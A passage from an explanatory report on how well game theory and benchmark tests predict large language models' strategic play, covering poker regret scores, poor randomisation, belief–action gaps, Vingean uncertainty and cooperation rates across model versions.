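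The researchers also scored 66,306 tournament decisions from 24 of these games by regret. An action's regret is the number of chips it gives up compared with the best available action, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra made zero-regret decisions 99.1 percent of the time. When the games were split into thirds by difficulty, its rate was at least 98.6 percent in each third. Most other frontier models fell to between 87 and 95 percent on the hardest games.

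These scores are impressive, and breaking even with an equilibrium player shows that a model rarely blunders. But a cleverer opponent could still exploit a model with zero regret. In rock-paper-scissors, every move earns the same on average against an opponent who picks each move at random with equal probability, so a player who always chooses rock has zero regret against that opponent, but would lose every round to someone who always chose paper.

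The games are also short, with GPT-6 Astra making fewer than three moves per match on average. The solved games are mostly the easier ones. The researchers could score decisions in only two of the 16 games in the hardest third of the benchmark. Even a sample of one of the hardest games contains millions of distinct positions, too many to solve on a single computer. In the hard games that remain unsolved, we know that the frontier models beat the weaker ones, but not how far they are from perfect play.

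### Giving the same answer every time

The models' clearest departure from equilibrium is that they rarely randomise properly. In some positions, the equilibrium requires a mixed strategy, such as bluffing with a bad card part of the time. The researchers gave each model the same prompt ten times in these positions, and the strongest models nearly always chose the action that is more likely in equilibrium. GPT-6 Astra gave more than one answer in only 9 percent of these positions.

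GPT-5.4 is a partial exception, because its answers were close enough to the equilibrium mix that the true distance could be zero. The figures for some Google models are less informative, because the researchers ran them with a fixed random seed, which makes their ten answers repeat.

An opponent could gain very little by exploiting the habit in these games. One who knew exactly how GPT-6 Astra plays in the positions that call for mixing could gain about 0.02 chips per deal by best-responding. The average gain is 0.06 chips against the top group of models and 0.13 against the weakest. These figures assume that the model plays all its other moves at equilibrium, so they understate what an opponent could gain from a model that makes other mistakes. The gain would also be far larger in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where randomising is the only skill.

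In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) found the same habit in older models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They used the 11–20 game, in which players at equilibrium randomize over the numbers from 15 to 20. Several models chose numbers in this range, and some mentioned the equilibrium in their reasoning, but they settled on one number or a few. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.25 to 0.75 made little difference, perhaps because the models' reasoning kept leading to the same number.

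This makes a model's next action easier to predict than equilibrium theory suggests, at least for an observer who has seen the same model answer the same prompt. Prediction is harder for an observer who knows only the equilibrium, because more than one action can be optimal. When GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose different actions in a solved game, both actions were optimal 83 percent of the time.

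### Reasoning about the opponent

The evidence that current models reason strategically is weakest for predicting what the other player will do. Shadarevian and colleagues had a language model rate the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves from 0 to 3 on how much it considered the opponent, the player's own hidden cards and future turns. In games where hidden cards mattered most, each extra point for reasoning about them was associated with 1.15 more chips than in other games. For planning, the difference was 0.93 chips in games where turns depended most on one another. Reasoning about the opponent showed no clear benefit, even in games where the opponent mattered most.

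The researchers then replaced the opponent with a program that followed a written strategy. The models won 0.72 more chips per game when they were shown the strategy than when they played the same deals without seeing it. In five solved games, the researchers rated each model's play from 0 (the worst possible response to the program) to 1 (the best). GPT-5.4 scored about 1 when it knew the strategy and 0.81 when it didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 1 when it knew the strategy and 0.71 when it didn't. Llama scored 0.53 either way, so it apparently made no use of the strategy.

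Knowing the opponent therefore helps a strong model, but the models had almost no chance to learn about their opponents in the tournament, because each match was one deal against a stranger. A failure to benefit from reasoning about the opponent here is weak evidence about longer interactions, where a player can learn from what the other has done.

A model can work out the equilibrium strategy correctly and still do badly against an opponent that doesn't follow it. In one small game with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, both players know who holds the queen. At equilibrium, a player with the king bets, and a player with the jack bluffs with probability 9/13, which leaves the player with the queen indifferent between calling and folding. GPT-6 Astra worked this out in its reasoning and bluffed, but Llama always called with the queen, so Astra lost six chips per bluff. Astra's rating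 for this game was −0.95, although it ranked first overall. A less sophisticated player who assumed that Llama would call would have done better.

### From observation to belief to action

A player must observe what has happened, form a belief about the opponent and choose an action that fits that belief. A failure at any of these steps can lead to a bad move.

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli isolated the last step by telling each model how many levels deep its opponent reasoned and checking whether it chose the best response. They used the guessing game, the 11–20 game and a new six-by-six payoff table without a story. Most models chose correctly even against deep opponents. Many of their errors in the guessing game were arithmetic mistakes, and widening the accepted margin from 5 to 10 percent of the right number was often enough to count those answers as correct.

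In a further test, the models formed their own beliefs about different opponents in the guessing game. Against humans, o3 usually stopped at level 2, which would have come close to winning in Nagel's classroom. Against an expert, another language model or itself, it chose the equilibrium. DeepSeek R1 also stopped at level 2 against humans but went to level 3 against a language model. Some models explained that a language model has learned from human writing and would probably think one step further than a person. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but the choices did change with the opponent. Predicting a model's move may therefore require knowing who it thinks it is playing.

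Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a much weaker link between belief and action. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose parameters are public, so they could train a linear probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a hidden fact, such as the opponent's strategy, from the numbers inside the language model. They call the probe's prediction the model's internal belief.

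These internal beliefs were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs in four of five tests, but they became unreliable when the task needed several steps. For instance, when two types of opponent differed only in how often they played each move, the larger models' beliefs identified the right type more than 75 percent of the time. Accuracy fell below 65 percent when each type also switched strategy between "red" and "blue" rounds. The models also used new evidence less well as a repeated game went on. By round 10, the correlation between their updates and those required by probability theory had dropped to less than half its starting value.

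The models then made poor use of their beliefs. In about 95 percent of repeated games with two actions, the model would have earned more by choosing the best response to its internal belief. Llama earned only about a third of the possible improvement over random play. One cause was a bias toward the letter A. The models often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the better action, but they were much less reliable when B was better. Writing the internal belief into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently improve payoffs.

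It is debatable whether a probe finds a belief or just information that the model never uses. In the two-action games, a probe given only the raw record of moves estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well as one that read the model's internal state, so the "belief" there may be little more than a count of past moves. Either way, the models had enough information to choose well and did not, since they also failed to act on the beliefs they stated in words.

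The difference between the two studies probably has a lot to do with how the models answered. Sobotka and colleagues told them to reply with only a single letter, so they couldn't write out their reasoning. Their models were also smaller. In GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action mostly closed with two actions but reopened with three.

In small games, the strongest models seem fairly good at choosing actions that suit their beliefs about an opponent when they have time to reason. With the opposing program known, GPT-5.4 came close to the best possible response. They are weaker at forming correct beliefs from an opponent's past moves. Most of the models in Zhang and Sarkar's ring game did worse when they had to infer the opponent's depth of reasoning from past moves than when the prompt described it.

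### The missing human baseline

Shadarevian and colleagues included no human players, so these results don't show whether current models would beat skilled people. GPT-6 Astra's rating of +0.72 chips means only that it is better than the average of these twelve models.

Specialised systems have a longer record against people. Pluribus's developers described it in 2019 as superhuman at multiplayer poker. In 2022, Cicero's developers claimed human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. Cicero used language models, but each system was built to play one game, so their success is weak evidence of how well a general-purpose model would play a new game after reading the rules in a prompt.

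The best-known public contest for general-purpose models is Game Arena, run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science competition site. It opened in August 2025 with a chess knockout between eight language models, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the contest was adding poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and deception. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash then led all the rankings, but newer models have appeared since.

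Game Arena's rankings also compare models only with each other, so the top model could be a mediocre player by human standards or better than any person. Testing this would require matches against strong human players, with enough hands or games to separate skill from luck.

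## Is a stronger strategic reasoner easier to predict in theory?

A stronger reasoner is easier to predict in some games and harder to predict in others. It can be easier because a game often has many bad actions but only one best action. An observer who knows the rules and the player's goals can work out the best action, and a stronger player will choose it more reliably. In quantal response models, a stronger player has a higher λ, which pushes the probability of the best action towards 1.

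This argument works if there is a single best action and the observer can identify it. Many games don't meet that condition.

### Games with a dominant strategy

An action is dominant if it gives a higher payoff than every alternative, whatever the other players do. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating against a defector and 2 points more against a cooperator. A quantal response player with λ = 1 defects between 73 and 88 percent of the time, depending on what it expects the other player to do. With λ = 5, it defects more than 99 percent of the time. The stronger player is easier to predict here, and an observer can predict it without knowing what it believes about its opponent.

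The observer needs to know what the player cares about. Suppose a player values each of the other prisoner's points at 0.8 of one of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 2.4 = 5.4 and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting is worth 1.8, so cooperation is dominant. At a weight of 0.5, neither action is dominant, because the player would rather defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. An observer who assumes that players care only about their own points will be wrong about a skilled altruist more often than about a careless altruist.

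### Matching pennies with unequal stakes

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose the matcher wins more for two heads than for two tails. The table gives the matcher's gain, which is also the mismatcher's loss.

| | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|
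| **Matcher plays heads** | +3 | −1 |
| **Matcher plays tails** | −1 | +1 |

No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always want to switch. At equilibrium, the matcher has to mix heads and tails so that the mismatcher gains nothing by favouring either side. If the matcher plays heads with probability p, its average gain is:

- 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 if the mismatcher plays heads
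- −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p if the mismatcher plays tails

The two are equal when p = 1/3, and the matcher then gains an average of 1/3 of a point per round. The same calculation shows that the mismatcher also plays heads a third of the time. Matching heads pays three times as much as matching tails, but the matcher rarely plays heads because the large prize makes it dangerous for the mismatcher, who would avoid heads altogether if the matcher played it more often. If the prize rises from 3 to 7, both players choose heads only a fifth of the time.

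An observer who knows the payoffs can forecast the totals from 900 rounds between two equilibrium players well. The matcher will play heads about 300 times, with a 95% chance that the count falls between 272 and 328, and will finish about 300 points ahead, give or take 80. But the best forecast of the matcher's next coin is "tails", which will be wrong a third of the time however long the observer has watched.

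The matcher has good reason to stay unpredictable, because if the mismatcher could predict its every choice, the matcher would lose 1 point per round instead of gaining 1/3. A weak player with a habit is easier to predict than a strong player who randomises correctly. Current models rarely randomise well, so they may be easier to predict in such games than the theory suggests.

A strong player can also become predictable when its opponent is weak. If the mismatcher carelessly plays heads half the time, the matcher does best by playing heads every round, which earns an average of 1 point per round. Anyone who knows the mismatcher's habit can then predict the matcher's every move, at least until the mismatcher notices and changes.

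### Games with several equilibria

Two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 2 points for hearing their own favourite together, 1 point for hearing the other's favourite together, and 0 if they end up at different concerts. Both going to Bach is an equilibrium, and so is both going to Stravinsky. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each friend goes to their own favourite two-thirds of the time. They then meet only four times in nine and average 2/3 of a point each, less than the 1 point either would get if they always went to the other's favourite together.

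All three equilibria are consistent with perfect reasoning. Working out which one the players will reach, a problem theorists call equilibrium selection, takes information that isn't in the payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Predicting that answer depends more on knowing the players' culture than on knowing how well they reason.

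Repeated games can have far more equilibria. According to the folk theorem, which game theorists knew about for years before anyone published it, patient players in a game with no known last round can sustain almost any average payoffs in equilibrium. The rules must make those payoffs possible, and each player must get more than the others could hold it down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1 point per round. Possible outcomes include:

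- Ann and Bob always cooperate and get 3 points each per round.
- They always defect and get 1 point each.
- Bob always cooperates while Ann defects every second round, so she averages 4 points and he averages 1.5.

Bob accepts the lopsided arrangement if any departure from it would lead both players to defect forever, leaving him with 1 point per round. With these payoffs, the arrangement is an equilibrium if the chance of another round is always at least 85 percent.

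Knowing that Ann and Bob are both excellent reasoners therefore helps little in predicting which arrangement they will reach. Better reasoning may even make the outcome harder to predict, since players need memory and foresight to carry out the more complicated arrangements. Prediction becomes easier once they settle into a pattern, because at equilibrium neither gains by breaking it.

### Opponents of unknown depth

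In the two-thirds game, the best guess depends on how well everyone else reasons. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* describes the general problem, in which the value of a player's policy depends on all the other players' policies, which the player has to guess.

Suppose a share s of the group will choose 0, the equilibrium, and the rest will average 36.73, as Nagel's classroom players did. In a large group, the best guess is about:

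(2/3) × 36.73 × (1 − s)

This gives 24.5 if nobody chooses 0, 12.2 if half the group does, and 0 if everyone does. An excellent reasoner could make any of these guesses without making a mistake. Reasoning deeper than necessary doesn't help, since a player who goes two steps beyond the others loses to one who goes only one step beyond them.

Predicting this player's guess requires knowing what it believes about the group. A stronger player will probably have more accurate beliefs, which helps an observer who also knows the group well, but not one who knows only that the player is strong. For example, OpenAI's o3 usually stopped at level 2 against humans but chose the equilibrium against experts.

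### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The strongest case for predictability is about outcomes. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, considers the belief that Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, is better than an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player would guess either man's next move by looking for the best move they could find, so the belief wouldn't change their guess. It would only change their forecast of the result, which is that Kasparov will probably win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns but can predict that they will arrive at the airport.

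Yudkowsky calls this state of knowledge Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about minds much cleverer than his own. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes it as becoming less confident about a program's exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. Its main example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all.

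Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes that this limit applies only to unaided prediction. Someone with a copy of the program could run it and see its move. Someone with a copy of a language model could estimate the probability of each action but couldn't predict which one the software will sample.

Arbital also compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. On each turn, you assign a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An unexpected move from Deep Blue probably has an advantage you missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. A forecast of each move can therefore leave out much of what you know about the outcome.

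A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that being able to predict an outcome without predicting the steps towards it is unremarkable. A thermostat set to 20 degrees will keep a room at 20 degrees, even though nobody can say when the heating will come on. The objection seems right, and it shows that outcomes can be predictable without much intelligence. The system only has to correct its course towards a known target and have enough power to reach it. In chess, that power is skill relative to the opponent.

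The Elo formula forecasts results from the difference between two players' skill ratings. For a gap of d points, the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 0.64 when d = 100, 0.76 when d = 200, 0.91 when d = 400 and 0.99 when d = 800. A draw counts as half a point, so a player who scores 0.91 might win 91 games in 100 and lose 9, or win 82 and draw 18. Because the forecast depends only on the gap, two champions with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, just as two equally rated beginners do. Greater skill therefore doesn't make a player's results easier to predict if its opponents improve equally.

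Moves can also be predictable in simple, closed settings, which Arbital treats as an exception because the observer may already know the optimal play. Small card games that a computer can solve are a good example. In the ones that Shadarevian and colleagues solved, an observer with the solution could have ruled out almost every action that GPT-6 Astra didn't take, except where several actions were equally good.

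### Unknown goals and open-ended games

Skill makes an outcome more certain only if the observer knows which outcome the player is aiming for. The forecast that Kasparov will win assumes that he wants to. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a player rated 400 points above the opponent has taken a bribe and will lose on purpose. The player's expected score falls from 0.91 to 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.82, and even a much larger rating gap could not raise it above 0.9. Watching the moves may not help a weaker observer, who can't tell whether a strange move is brilliant or deliberately bad.

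We can still make some predictions without knowing the goal. Arbital gives the example of finding superconducting cables in an alien machine. We could guess that they carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for, because power is useful for many purposes. Similar reasoning helps predict some of a system's intermediate steps, but not their final outcome.

Unknown goals can also prevent perfectly rational players from predicting each other. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, illustrate this with a version of matching pennies played for treats. If both players choose heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both choose tails, B buys A a milk shake. When the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. They play every day and see all past moves, but neither knows how much the other likes each treat.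 In the simplest case, where the players don't look ahead, the argument has four steps:

1. Suppose A predicts B's next move and therefore chooses heads or tails for certain. If B predicts well, she will foresee this and also make a definite choice. But no pair of definite choices suits both players, so at least one of them has predicted badly.
2. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them randomises.
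3. A rational player randomises only when both choices are worth exactly the same to her. If B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127, her liking for the four treats has to balance at exactly that probability.
4. The past moves allow only a finite number of predictions, but her tastes could take any value in a continuous range. The chance of an exact balance is zero.

Foster and Young extend the result to players who do look ahead, however they learn. In their manuscript, they write that some player predicts badly in almost every period, but in the abstract of the published paper, *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, they claim this only for "a positive fraction of the time". The weaker wording better fits their formal definition, under which a player fails to learn if its average squared error doesn't shrink to zero.

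An outside observer may be able to predict more than the players can. Foster and Young point out that if each player in matching pennies responds to how often the other has played heads and tails, their average play approaches the mixed equilibrium, even though neither learns to predict the other's next move.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion under different assumptions. Their players assign probabilities to the strategies others might use and update them as they play. This works if each player gives some initial probability to what the others actually do, which is hard to arrange because the others' best strategies depend on their own beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs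 that can themselves consult it. In a known repeated game, such players eventually come close to equilibrium. In ordinary matching pennies, players who care little about the future eventually choose heads about half the time.

The two results don't contradict each other, because payoffs in Wyeth and colleagues' setting can't vary by arbitrary real numbers and the oracle can make heads and tails exactly equal in value. But no real player has such an oracle. A computer could approximate one ever more closely, but nobody could tell how close it was at any given time. Even players who learned each other's probabilities perfectly still couldn't predict whether the next coin would show heads or tails.

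The argument for predictable outcomes also assumes a fixed game, such as chess, where the rules limit what a player can do to win. In an open-ended setting, a strong reasoner may find an action the observer never considered, such as persuading the opponent to resign. Even a correct forecast of the outcome may leave out something important about how it is reached. The visitor can be sure of reaching the airport without knowing whether the driver will run a red light.

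### When it pays to be predictable

A player in the concert game can gain by making her choice obvious. If the Bach fan buys a non-refundable ticket and shows it to her friend, his best response is to join her. She then gets 2 points instead of the 2/3 she would average in the mixed equilibrium. Schelling called this a commitment and argued that a player can gain power by giving up options. An army that burns the bridges behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight.

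Good reasoning can make commitment harder. Suppose the Bach fan has no ticket and threatens to stay home unless her friend agrees to Bach. If he goes to Stravinsky anyway, she gets 0 points by staying home and 1 by joining him. If he knows that she always chooses the best action available at the time, he will ignore the threat.

A player might therefore want others to doubt its rationality. H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon's chief of staff, recalled that Nixon called this the "madman theory" and wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to end the war. A small doubt can be enough. Suppose a rival that ignores a threat gains 1 point if nothing happens and loses 20 if the player carries it out. The rival should back down if it thinks the chance of that is greater than 1 in 21. But a reputation for madness also makes a player's promises less believable, and a frightened rival may strike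 first.

An observer who sees erratic behaviour, such as Gemini's in some simulated crises, therefore can't immediately tell whether it is confusion, noise or a tactic. Steady behaviour can be tactical too, and a player that is predictable because predictability benefits it may behave differently when its incentives change.

### Predictions by type of game

The table assumes that the players are competent and that the observer knows the game and the players' goals but can't run copies of the players.

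| Game | Next action | Frequency of actions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategy, such as the one-round prisoner's dilemma | Predictable | Predictable | Predictable |
| Zero-sum with a mixed equilibrium, such as matching pennies | At best, which action is likelier | Predictable if both play the equilibrium | Average gain over many rounds, but not the winner of one round |
| Several equilibria, such as the choice of concert | Predictable only with a convention, focal point or commitment | Depends on which equilibrium the players reach | Depends on which equilibrium the players reach |
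| Repeated prisoner's dilemma with no known end | Predictable once a pattern has formed | Predictable once a pattern has formed | At first, only a wide range of possible averages |
| Opponents of unknown depth, such as the two-thirds game | Predictable if the observer knows the player's beliefs about the group | Roughly predictable from similar groups | Roughly the winning number, but not who wins |
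| Chess with a large skill gap | Often unpredictable | Partly predictable from past games | The likely winner |

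## Can tests forecast how a model will play?

Tests can forecast fairly well how often the same version of a model will cooperate or accept an offer in a similar game. The forecasts can be badly wrong after the model is updated. Forecasters need tests because theory often can't show whether two skilled players will cooperate in a repeated game. That depends partly on each model's strategic disposition, meaning its measured tendency to cooperate, retaliate, forgive or exploit. Some papers call this a "personality" or "fingerprint".

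### Similar skill, different levels of cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) analyses 826,990 decisions by 25 models from seven developers. The models played 38 games, including auctions, bargaining games, the guessing game and several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Each prompt described the payoffs in words, listed the earlier rounds and stated the total number of rounds. Random letters such as J and F replaced the names of the actions, so a model couldn't react to a word like "cooperate".

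The models were much alike in coordination and in strategic depth, a category that includes the guessing game. Affonso reports a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. But in the ten games that test cooperation, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5 percent (Claude Opus 4.6). People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas, according to a review of earlier experiments that Affonso cites.

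Affonso suggests that models learn competitive skill from similar training text, while each developer's later training shapes how cooperative they are. This is plausible, but the study only compares finished models, so it can't show what caused the difference.

The models also came close to equilibrium frequencies in matching pennies, but this need not conflict with the evidence that they rarely randomise properly. Affonso shuffled the order of the options in every round, so a model that always chose the option listed first would have played heads about half the time.

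According to Affonso, knowing who developed a model is more useful for predicting its cooperation than knowing its size, reasoning ability or generation. This holds mostly for Anthropic, whose four larger models cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 percent of the time and whose two small ones cooperated about 40 percent of the time. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 percent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8 percent, so for these two companies the developer is of very little use in predicting cooperation. The wording of the models' reasoning showed the same pattern. When Anthropic's models were excluded, models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different developers.

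The models at the two extremes also faced different opponents. Nine larger models, including Opus 4.6, played only against simple programs, such as one that always defects. The other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate less with uncooperative partners, so the difference in opponents could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 percent of the time right after its opponent cooperated.

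### From one version to the next

OpenAI's small models cooperated less from one generation to the next, while Google's cooperated more. All the models in this table faced the same opponents.

| Series | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, Mini** | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| **OpenAI, Nano** | – | GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1% | GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% |
| **Google, Flash** | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

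Affonso's headline figure for OpenAI is a 33-fold fall in cooperation, from 50.3 to 1.5 percent, but this compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano one. The decline is still large within each size. Affonso also wrongly warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". Defections would nearly double, from about 50 to 94 percent of moves.

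A forecast that each newest model would behave like the one before it would still have been wrong by 32 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini and 28 for Gemini 3 Flash. Guessing the human average of 37 percent would have been slightly better, with errors of 31 and 20 points.

Extending the trend is also risky, because a trend among a company's small models is a poor guide to its larger ones. The decline in cooperation among OpenAI's small models suggested that later models would hardly cooperate at all, but GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. This may not be a true reversal, since GPT-5.4 is larger and played only against the simple programs.

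Anthropic's larger models played almost the same way in version 4.6 as in 4.5, so a test of 4.5 would have forecast 4.6 well. But the step between those versions is small, and nobody could have known in advance that the old results would still hold.

### The last round

Backward induction predicts no cooperation in a known last round, but people still cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time at that point, according to earlier experiments that Affonso cites. The models followed three patterns over ten rounds:

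- **Cooperating to the end.** Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated 99 to 100 percent of the time in round 1 and about 57 percent in round 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, at 59 percent in round 10.
- **Defecting at the end.** Gemini 3 Pro started at 87 percent and stayed above 54 percent through round 9, but never cooperated in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell to zero in the last round.
- **Defecting throughout.** GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7 percent of the time in every round.

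The Claude models' fall to 57 percent probably has little to do with the game ending. Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 91.7 percent of the time after an opponent's cooperation and 4.1 percent after a defection. If 63 percent of its opponents cooperated in round 9, these rates alone would produce 59 percent cooperation in round 10. A cooperative partner could therefore expect Sonnet to cooperate in the last round much more than 59 percent of the time.

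Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, while the Gemini models build trust in order to exploit it in the last round. The models' written reasoning fits this account, since the Claude models mention fairness even in round 10, while the Gemini models switch from "trust" and "reputation" to "defect". But Affonso acknowledges that the Claude models may not have applied backward induction. The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a prompt that points out that nobody can retaliate after round 10. A model that values cooperation should keep cooperating, while one that had overlooked the point might start defecting.

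A cooperation rate averaged over the whole game can hide how a model's play changes from round to round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56 percent of the time overall, but that figure is no use for predicting its move in round 10. An observer who had seen the round-by-round pattern could have predicted that move almost perfectly.

Knowing the opponent's last move also helps predict a model's next one. Sonnet 4.6 came close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's previous move, doing so more than nine times in ten. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6 percent of the time after cooperation but only 0.3 percent after defection. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2 percent) than after cooperation (14.3 percent).

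Affonso sorts the models into types by these rates, but the labels are imprecise. He calls GPT-4.1 a forgiving reciprocator and Gemini 3 Pro a "grudge-holder", even though GPT-4.1 cooperated less often after a defection (1.5 percent of the time, against 2.8 percent for Gemini 3 Pro). The rates are therefore a better basis for forecasts than the labels.

These results come from a preprint by a single author. The larger models played each combination of game and opponent only once, and some models' cooperation rates are based on as few as 56 matches. With so few matches, a rate could be off by about 12 points either way, which matters for comparing similar models but not for comparing GPT-5 Nano with Claude Opus 4.6. A more serious problem is that the games are abstract. Affonso planned to test different cover stories and goals but did not do so at scale, so we don't know how well the rates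 would predict a model's behavior in a negotiation over a real contract.

### Forecasts from a few scenarios

Za, Panos and Cuhel tried to predict models' choices directly in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (2026). They collected over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Their method uses a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios to forecast its behaviour in held-out scenarios. The forecasts had an average R² of 0.51 and a maximum of 0.70.

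R² compares the forecast errors with the errors from always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − forecast)² / Σ(actual − average)²

R² is 1 if every forecast is exactly right and 0 if the forecasts are no better than always guessing the average. At an R² of 0.51, the forecasts account for about half of the variance. Because variance is measured in squared units, the typical error shrinks by only 30 percent. For example, if a model's cooperation rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, always guessing the average will typically be wrong by 20 points. Forecasts with an R² of 0.51 will typically be wrong by 14 points, and those with an R² of 0.70 by 11.

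This is a good result from so few observations. But 0.70 is the best case, and it was the only figure given in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper. An R² of 0.51 leaves about half the variance unexplained. Some of that may be variation between identical runs, which no forecast of this kind could remove. The rest may come from details of the scenarios that the method misses, in which case more calibration could help. Even a perfect forecast of how often a model cooperates would leave its individual choices uncertain.

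Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" pushed different model families in opposite directions. This may be partly because the word is ambiguous. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rational player could always take the higher payoff now or protect a profitable relationship. Za and colleagues suggest that people could use such instructions to steer agents. Users would have to test the instruction on each model first, because it may have the opposite effect on a different family.

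### Playing against a copy

Models may cooperate differently when they believe they are playing against themselves. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) reported such an effect in a public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. Za and colleagues' experiments suggest that cooperation depends on whether the model expects the other player to make the same choice, rather than on loyalty to its own kind. The model cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with its own as with a correlated copy.

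A short calculation shows why a selfish player might do this. Suppose a player thinks that its opponent will make the same choice as it does with probability q. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier in the report, the expected payoffs are:

- cooperate: 3q
- defect: q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. This reasoning is disputed because the player's choice doesn't cause the opponent's choice. A player who treats the opponent's move as already settled would still defect.

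*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) supports the idea that expected correlation matters. The researchers told models how similar the other player was and had another model classify the reasons they wrote down. As the stated similarity increased, more of the reasoning assumed that similar players would reach the same decision, up to 96 percent in some conditions. The models gave significant weight to their own payoffs throughout and rarely showed concern for everyone's welfare.

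Forecasting is still difficult, because models interpret the same similarity score differently. Some treat it as the probability q that the other player will match their move, but they must then assume what the other player does otherwise. Usually they assume defection, so cooperating earns 3q and defecting earns 1, and cooperation is better whenever q is above one third. A few assume that the other player will do the opposite of what they do, which brings the threshold back to 5/7. With a score of 50 percent, a model that makes the first assumption should cooperate and one that makes the second should defect, although both are calculating correctly.

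Expected correlation may matter less in games where both players want to match. In the coordination experiments of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), telling models they were playing a copy or a person, instead of just another language model, had little effect on average, but the effect differed between reasoning models and others.

### Predicting an unfamiliar negotiator

A company whose software negotiates with another company's agent may not know which model that agent uses. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) examines how well an observer could predict such an agent's next decision after seeing a few of its earlier games.

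They used two kinds of game. In bargaining, two agents take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which loses value with each delay. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller discuss the price of an item, and each may not know what it is worth to the other. The researchers trained their predictor on games between 13 agents that differed only in the underlying language model. They then tested it on 91 agents that students had built for a competition, all using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but with different prompts, control programs and fixed rules. The predictor worked as follows:

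1. It turned each decision into a row of a table, containing the current offer, the earlier offers and a numerical summary of the conversation.
2. A small language model read the same public information. The researchers ignored its answer but added numbers from its internal state to the row.
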